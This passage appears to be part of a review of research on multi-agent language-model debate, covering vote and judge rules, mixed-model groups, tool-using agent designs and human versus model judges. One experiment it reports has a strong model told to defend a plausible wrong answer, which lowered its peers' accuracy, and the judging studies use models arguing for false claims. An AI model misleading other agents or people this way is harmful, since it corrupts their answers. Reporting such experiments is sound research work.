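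That result came from older models in an adversarial debate, and later studies of cooperative debate had different results. The moderator that Hu, Wan and colleagues trained became much better at choosing a right answer that was already present. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same final rule after every round and found that accuracy levelled off without a clear decline. But their judge only broke ties, so the result doesn't show whether a weak judge can now follow a long adversarial debate.

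### Choosing an answer by verification

A majority vote cannot choose a correct answer that most agents reject. Zhao and colleagues call the share of questions with such an answer "recoverable headroom". Let $H$ be that share in round 1, $M$ the share of questions on which no agent is right, and $V$ the share on which the vote is right. The gain of a final answer over the round 1 vote is then

$$G = HR + MI - VL,$$

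where $R$ is the rate at which the procedure recovers outvoted right answers, $I$ the rate at which it finds right answers that no agent had given, and $L$ the rate at which it loses right votes.

In one test on 300 MMLU questions, four agents based on Qwen3-4B voted for the right answer on 217 before debating. On another 35, only a minority of the agents had the right answer, and the debate recovered 16 of these. It also solved two questions that no agent had answered correctly at first and lost six that the first vote had got right, for a total of 229 and a net gain of 12. Most of the gain therefore came from right answers that some agent had given before the debate.

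Zhao and colleagues propose to recover more of these answers by checking the evidence for each one. In their mathematical model, an answer receives extra votes according to how well it holds up when checked, and a correct minority wins if its extra votes exceed the majority's lead. The system they tested is much simpler. It tells the agents to verify each other's answers and then takes a majority vote, and a judge reviews the solutions only if the vote is tied.

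They applied this rule to saved debates among four groups of Qwen3-4B agents on five benchmarks:

| Exchanges | Majority vote | Vote, with a judge for ties | At least one agent right | Tied votes | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 76.5% | 84.0% | 8.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 78.0% | 85.3% | 6.7% | 72.1% |
| 2 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 82.2% | 3.6% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 2.0% | 91.7% |
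| 5 | 78.2% | 78.2% | 79.3% | 0.8% | 95.8% |

The judge added less than half a point at every stage. Nearly all of the improvement appeared in the majority vote itself, most of it after one exchange. Meanwhile, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 84.0% to 79.3%, so by the end even a perfect judge could have gained only about one point over the vote. A judge that can overrule the majority would have the most room to improve on the vote in round 1 or after the first exchange.

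The verification instruction made no overall difference either. Debates with it ended at 78.2% accuracy, and debates with an ordinary instruction to compare solutions ended at 78.1%.

A separate experiment tested whether agents respond to the quality of reasoning. For questions that the agents had answered both rightly and wrongly, the researchers showed an agent either correct or faulty reasoning of the same length, with all final answers removed. Agents favoured the right answer more after reading correct reasoning than after reading faulty reasoning, in all four combinations of model and benchmark. In the weakest case, the average difference was equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer by about seven. Sound arguments therefore have some advantage, which a better selection rule might use.

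The experiment's most striking result is less useful. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5% when agents read three messages supporting the correct answer, but the researchers needed the answer key to write those messages. When they left the answer out of the messages, accuracy stayed near its starting level. The accuracy test also didn't include a condition with three messages supporting a wrong answer. The rise isn't evidence that the agents verified anything, because agents that simply follow their peers would have shown the same rise.

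In this study, debate with Qwen3-4B outscored voting at a similar budget: ordinary debate averaged 74.8% after three exchanges, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 independent answers. About four fifths of that lead came from 60 questions on moral scenarios, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. In five later runs, ordinary debate averaged 68% on the same questions, a difference far larger than the variation between those runs. An unreported change in the procedure or in how the program read the answers may therefore have affected the comparison.

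### Summarizers

A summarizer is most useful when answers have no standard form. Two good explanations or software designs rarely match word for word, so a program can't choose a winner by counting matching answers. The agents can still vote for one of the texts, but a summarizer can combine the best parts of several. The summarizer can also drop a correct minority argument or join parts that do not fit together.

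Direct comparisons between summarizers and votes are hard to find. Kaesberg's judge is similar to a summarizer because it writes a new answer from all the final solutions and does not have to pick one. Its results were mixed, and it was tested on questions with short, fixed answers, where a summarizer helps least.

Choi and colleagues' centralized debates, which scored below a plain vote, also resemble summarizing. But their central agent rewrote the answer every round, so its errors could carry over to the next. The merged software designs in Kanamarlapudi and K's experiment scored below a single agent's draft. A fairer test on open-ended work would give the same finished drafts to a summarizer and to a group of voters, then have people rate the results without knowing which method produced them.

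## How the models in the group and the type of task change these effects

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In this invented example, six agents debate in a ring or a full network, and they are either copies of one model or six different models.

| | Ring | Full network | Effect of the extra links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six copies of one model | 72% | 70% | −2 points |
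| Six different models | 74% | 79% | +5 points |

Groups of different models score 5 points higher in the full network than in the ring, while copies of one model score 2 points lower. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, is 7 points. Copies may do worse in the full network because they tend to make the same mistakes, so extra links mostly repeat the same errors. The full network leads by 1.5 points on average, but choosing it for that reason would be a mistake for anyone running copies of one model.

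Published results tentatively support this pattern. Li, Du and colleagues found that a ring did at least as well as a full network when the group consisted of copies of one model, whereas the full network scored highest in Huang and colleagues' group of different models. But the two studies also used different questions, models and group sizes, any of which could explain the difference.

A proper test of the interaction needs all four combinations in one experiment with many questions. If each combination gets a different set of 100 questions and accuracy is near 75%, the standard error is about 4.3 points for each score and 8.7 points for the interaction. The seven-point interaction in the example could easily be chance.

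### Six factors in a logic puzzle

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) varied six factors in debates about Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. They first solved the puzzle alone, then discussed one character at a time and revised their whole solution after each discussion. A majority vote settled each role, and GPT-5 broke ties.

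The standard team had one strong, one medium and one weak model (gpt-5-nano, qwen-turbo and gemini-2.5-flash-lite). The table shows how each factor was related to the share of roles the group got right, estimated from 745 observations. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Change | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First answers 10 points more accurate | +6.0 points | 4.0 to 8.0 |
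| One more agent | +6.6 points | 3.9 to 9.3 |
| No clear majority in the first answers | +8.5 points | 4.6 to 12.4 |
| One more character in the puzzle | −3.0 points | −4.4 to −1.6 |
| A second pass through the discussion | +1.9 points | −1.0 to 4.8 |
| Agents see one another's confidence | +2.3 points | −1.0 to 5.6 |
| Same order of discussion | +3.5 points | −0.2 to 7.2 |

Wu and colleagues (a different team from Wu, Sun and colleagues) conclude that the models' own reasoning ability matters most, while depth, visible confidence and order matter little. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second. None of the last three effects is statistically significant, but their intervals still allow gains of about five to seven points. "Order" here means the order in which the agents discuss the characters, so the result doesn't show which agent should speak first.

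The effect of group size is hard to interpret because the fourth agent was always the strongest model. Adding another weak agent might have done nothing.

The estimates also assume that each change has the same effect in every team, so they cannot show whether an effect depends on the team. However, Wu and colleagues report that changing the debate order, debate depth or visibility of confidence made hardly any difference in a team of three weak agents. Strong and weak models also responded differently to their peers. When gemini-2.5-flash started in a wrong majority, it ended with the right role 34.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% for gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

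Debate raised the share of puzzles that the group solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. These gains are much larger than those in other debate experiments, but the starting point was unusually low. On the four-character puzzles, the average agent's first solution was right 35.3% of the time, twice as often as the group's vote before debate. That can happen when two weak agents outvote a strong one, so much of the gain may come from weak agents adopting the strong agent's solution. The agents also revised their solutions many times, and there was no control group that revised without reading messages.

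### Larger groups

Other experiments changed the number of agents without deliberately adding a stronger one. In M3MAD-Bench, accuracy on MATH rose from 53.4% with two agents to 56.6% with six. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gain is modest and uncertain. Kaesberg and colleagues tested groups of one to ten agents and found accuracy tended to rise with size, but extra rounds before the vote did not help.

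Some of these gains would probably appear even if the agents exchanged no messages, because a larger group also has more votes, and two agents tie whenever they disagree.

### What a stronger peer passes on

Adding a different model makes the group more diverse and may also give it a stronger member. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. Each mixed group had two copies of one model (the receivers) and one agent running a different model (the peer). The control was a debate among three copies of the receiver model.

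They write $\Gamma$ for the peer model's accuracy minus the receiver model's in round 1. The receivers' readiness to adopt a right answer, which they call reception, is $\rho$. It is the probability that a receiver with a wrong answer becomes right after the first exchange, given that the peer was right. Their estimate of the receivers' gain over the control is

$$\text{gain} \approx \kappa\,\max(0,\Gamma)\,\rho,$$

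where the fitted value of $\kappa$ is about 1.09. If the peer is 20 points more accurate and reception is 60%, the gain should be about 13 points. If the peer is weaker than the receivers, it should be close to zero.

| Receivers | Peer | Task | Peer's advantage | Reception | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | hard MATH | +36.0 | 71.0% | +28.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | +23.3 | 17.9% | +5.0 |
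| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | hard MATH | +21.5 | 60.4% | +16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | hard MATH | +9.1 | 62.2% | +7.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B | hard MATH | −9.7 | 14.7% | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B | MuSiQue | −10.8 | 62.5% | +1.2 |

The hard MATH tests used 262 questions, each run three times. The MuSiQue test used 300 questions and the GSM8K test in the table used 100, with each question run once. Advantages and gains are in percentage points.

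The formula explained 99.5% of the variation in gains across the nine pairings used to fit it, while the peer's advantage alone explained 77.6%. That difference depends almost entirely on the small Llama-3.2-1B test. Without that test, the figures are 99.5% and 99.3%, so reception adds almost nothing to the fit.

Nilayam and colleagues then used the fitted formula to predict the gains for Qwen2.5-7B with two different peers. The formula predicted gains of 15.1 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 6.6 with Gemma-3-12B, and the actual gains were 16.9 and 7.9. This is good evidence that a stronger peer brings a larger gain, but weak evidence about reception, because reception was almost the same with both peers.

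### High reception with almost no gain

The MuSiQue result shows why readiness to adopt right answers is not enough. Let $S$ be the share of cases in which only the peer is right at first, and $T$ the share in which only the receiver is right. If receivers give up their right answers in a fraction $\eta$ of the second group, these disagreements change their accuracy by

$$S\rho - T\eta.$$

The two Gemma receivers gave 600 answers to the 300 questions. In 64 cases, the receiver was wrong and the Qwen peer was right, and the receiver corrected its answer in 40 of them (62.5%). In 131 cases, the receiver was right and the peer was wrong, and the receiver changed to a wrong answer in 31 of them. The net gain from these two groups was nine correct answers, or 1.5 points. Including all other cases and subtracting the control's change gives the published 1.17 points (95% interval −2.6 to 5.0).

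The receivers were still fairly selective about changing their answers. If they had abandoned right answers as readily as they corrected wrong ones, they would have lost about 82 right answers instead of 31, and their accuracy would have fallen by seven points. The simple formula does not capture this selectivity because it sets the effect of every weaker peer to zero.

Part of the formula's close fit also follows from how its terms are defined, as Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge. If the peer knows everything the receivers know, $T$ is zero and $\Gamma$ equals $S$, so the gain from disagreements must equal $\Gamma\rho$.

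Reception also depended heavily on the task. With the same Gemma receivers and Qwen peer, it was 62.5% on MuSiQue but only 14.7% on hard MATH. A designer therefore can't assume that the reception measured for a pair of models on one task will hold on another.

### Diversity or one stronger member?

If diversity itself is valuable, a mixed group should beat a group made up only of copies of its strongest model. The next table compares the two for five groups. The first column of figures is the average accuracy of the strongest model's copies when they debate one another, except for Gemma-2-2B, which answered alone. All scores come from the best round.

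| Mixed group | Stronger model alone or with its own copies | Mixed group's vote | At least one agent in the mixed group right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPT-OSS-120B, 2 Llama-3.1-70B | 81.1% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 GPT-OSS-120B, 2 GPT-4.1 | 80.8% | 81.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2 GPT-4.1 | 81.6% | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| 1 GPT-4.1, 2 Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 82.7% | 87.4% |
| 1 Gemma-2-2B, 2 Llama-3.2-1B | 61.0% | 48.0% | 71.0% |

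When one model was much stronger, the mixed group scored 8 to 13 points below it. When the models were similar, the mixed group scored about a point higher, but with 262 questions that difference could be chance. The large gains for weaker receivers therefore come mainly from having one stronger member in the group.

Nilayam and colleagues go further, saying that the group's vote never exceeded the influential peer's best accuracy. But they measure that peer's accuracy inside the mixed group, where it also benefits from the other agents. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, rose from 77.0% to 82.7% when it was grouped with two Gemini agents. So diversity could still help slightly when the models are about equally good.

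Mixed groups did not always use the right answers their agents gave. On 7% to 30% of all questions, depending on the group, at least one agent was right in round 1 but the final vote was wrong. On just 1% to 3% of questions, the group found a right answer that no agent had given in round 1.

In another test, different prompts and temperatures made three copies of Gemma-3-12B more varied. In round 1, at least one of them was right on 70.0% of questions, compared with 67.8% for uniform copies. But the varied group's vote was never more than 63.7% accurate, while the uniform group's reached 67.9%. The varied agents began 7.5 points less accurate on average, so this result does not show that diversity is useless. Debate raised the accuracy of their vote by about three points and barely changed the uniform group's.

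Calling the stronger model directly is often better than debate. The debates with a stronger peer used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one call to that peer, and in six of nine pairings, no round of debate beat that single answer. Nilayam and colleagues did not test a vote over several answers from the stronger model, which would have been harder to beat.

A group that relies on one strong member can also be misled by it. After four exchanges with GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen2.5-7B receivers were 21.4 points more accurate than in the control. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B to defend a plausible wrong answer, the receivers were 6.2 points less accurate than in the control.

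### When agents have to use tools

In question answering, every agent usually sees the whole problem and can write a complete answer. When a task requires tools, agents must also find information or take actions, and each step can change what they need to do next. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how different groups of agents handle such tasks. The latest version, from April 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 20 to 100 tasks per combination.

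The study compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without a vote, so this is not a vote-only baseline. In the centralized design, an orchestrator divides up the work and checks the results. In the decentralized design, all agents read one another's messages and debate. The hybrid design has an orchestrator but also allows some messages between the other agents.

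| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: web research | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench: office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft: crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

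The whole numbers are calculated from published relative changes. On Terminal-Bench, a sixth benchmark made up of command-line tasks, a single agent scored 34.4%, the independent design 35.0% and the centralized design 27.8%.

Financial analysis suits a group because one agent can search company filings while others study the news or the company's operations. Even independent agents gained about 20 points, so most of the centralized design's 28-point gain did not require agents to communicate.

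PlanCraft tasks are harder to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the object. A centralized group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used part of the group's budget.

Agents in these tasks also see different tool results and have to share them in short messages, which can leave out something important. Outvoting a wrong action later doesn't restore the files it changed or the materials it used up. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a similar problem in programming, where the best agents lost nearly half their capability when two shared the work.

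The best place for the stronger model can change too. When Li, Du and colleagues arranged models in a star to answer questions, the group did slightly better with the stronger model at the centre. In Kim and colleagues' web research tasks, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three model families. The workers do the searching, so a strong orchestrator may lack the information it needs if they find nothing useful.

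More agents also require more coordination. A curve fitted to the results predicts about 69 reasoning turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with 7.2 for one. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved as the group grew to seven agents, then got worse, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five in the centralized design.

### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized groups and 4.4 for centralized ones. These are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so 17.2 does not mean that independent groups failed 17 times as often. The figure for independent agents is hard to interpret because they exchange no messages and, by the paper's classification of errors, have no coordination failures.

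The difference in failed tasks is far smaller. Based on the paper's average success rates, independent groups failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, while centralized and decentralized groups failed about as often as one agent. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio. The log-based amplification figure had no significant direct effect on success after the paper accounted for other measurements.

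The token budgets were less equal than the paper suggests. A single agent had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens on the paper's scale, and the centralized design had 21.5. Their average success rates were almost the same, so the centralized groups must have used about three times as many tokens. Even with the extra tokens, they failed to beat a single agent on most benchmarks.

### The 45% threshold

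Kim and colleagues also estimate when additional agents stop helping. Let $B$ be a single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. In their model, adding agents changes performance in proportion to

$$0.040 - 0.236B.$$

The benefit of more agents depends on how well a single agent already performs. It reaches zero at $B = 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Above that level, they expect the losses from coordination to exceed the gains.

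The exact threshold is much less certain than it looks, because the first coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. Some of the observed averages also don't fit the threshold. A single agent scored 62.9% on WorkBench, yet decentralized groups did better. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored well below 45%, yet centralized groups did worse.

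The interaction is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remains significant. But that result only shows that tasks a single agent does well also tend to be easier for groups, not that groups lose their advantage over a single agent on those tasks.

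Other patterns have changed as the data grew. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, described an earlier set of 180 combinations. On the four original benchmarks, the extra work of coordination appeared to do more harm when a task had more tools, but this pattern was no longer significant once the data included two more benchmarks.

The full model picked the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for random choice. Those combinations came from benchmarks also used to fit the model, and its predictions of success rates were much weaker for new benchmarks. The model may help choose a design for a known type of task, but the 45% accuracy threshold is not a general rule for debate. In Li, Liu and Yuen's question-answering tests, the accuracy at which debate began to do harm ranged from about 40% to 84%, depending on the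 language model and its settings.

### Human and model judges

The type of judge may also matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to judge the same kind of adversarial debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again after three turns from each side.

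Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 judges. Accuracy did not improve when people heard only one model defend a single answer. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

The models started out far more accurate, so they had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues also arranged for about half of the judges in their balanced experiments to begin with a false general belief about the topic. The difference between people and these models therefore reflects both their starting beliefs and how they respond to arguments.

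Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no voting or discussion method significantly improved the accuracy of model panels.

The effect of a majority depended on whether the panel was diverse. In non-diverse panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted the correct one, even when the correct minority had been more confident before the discussion. In diverse panels, a correct majority won over judges in the minority more often than a wrong majority did.
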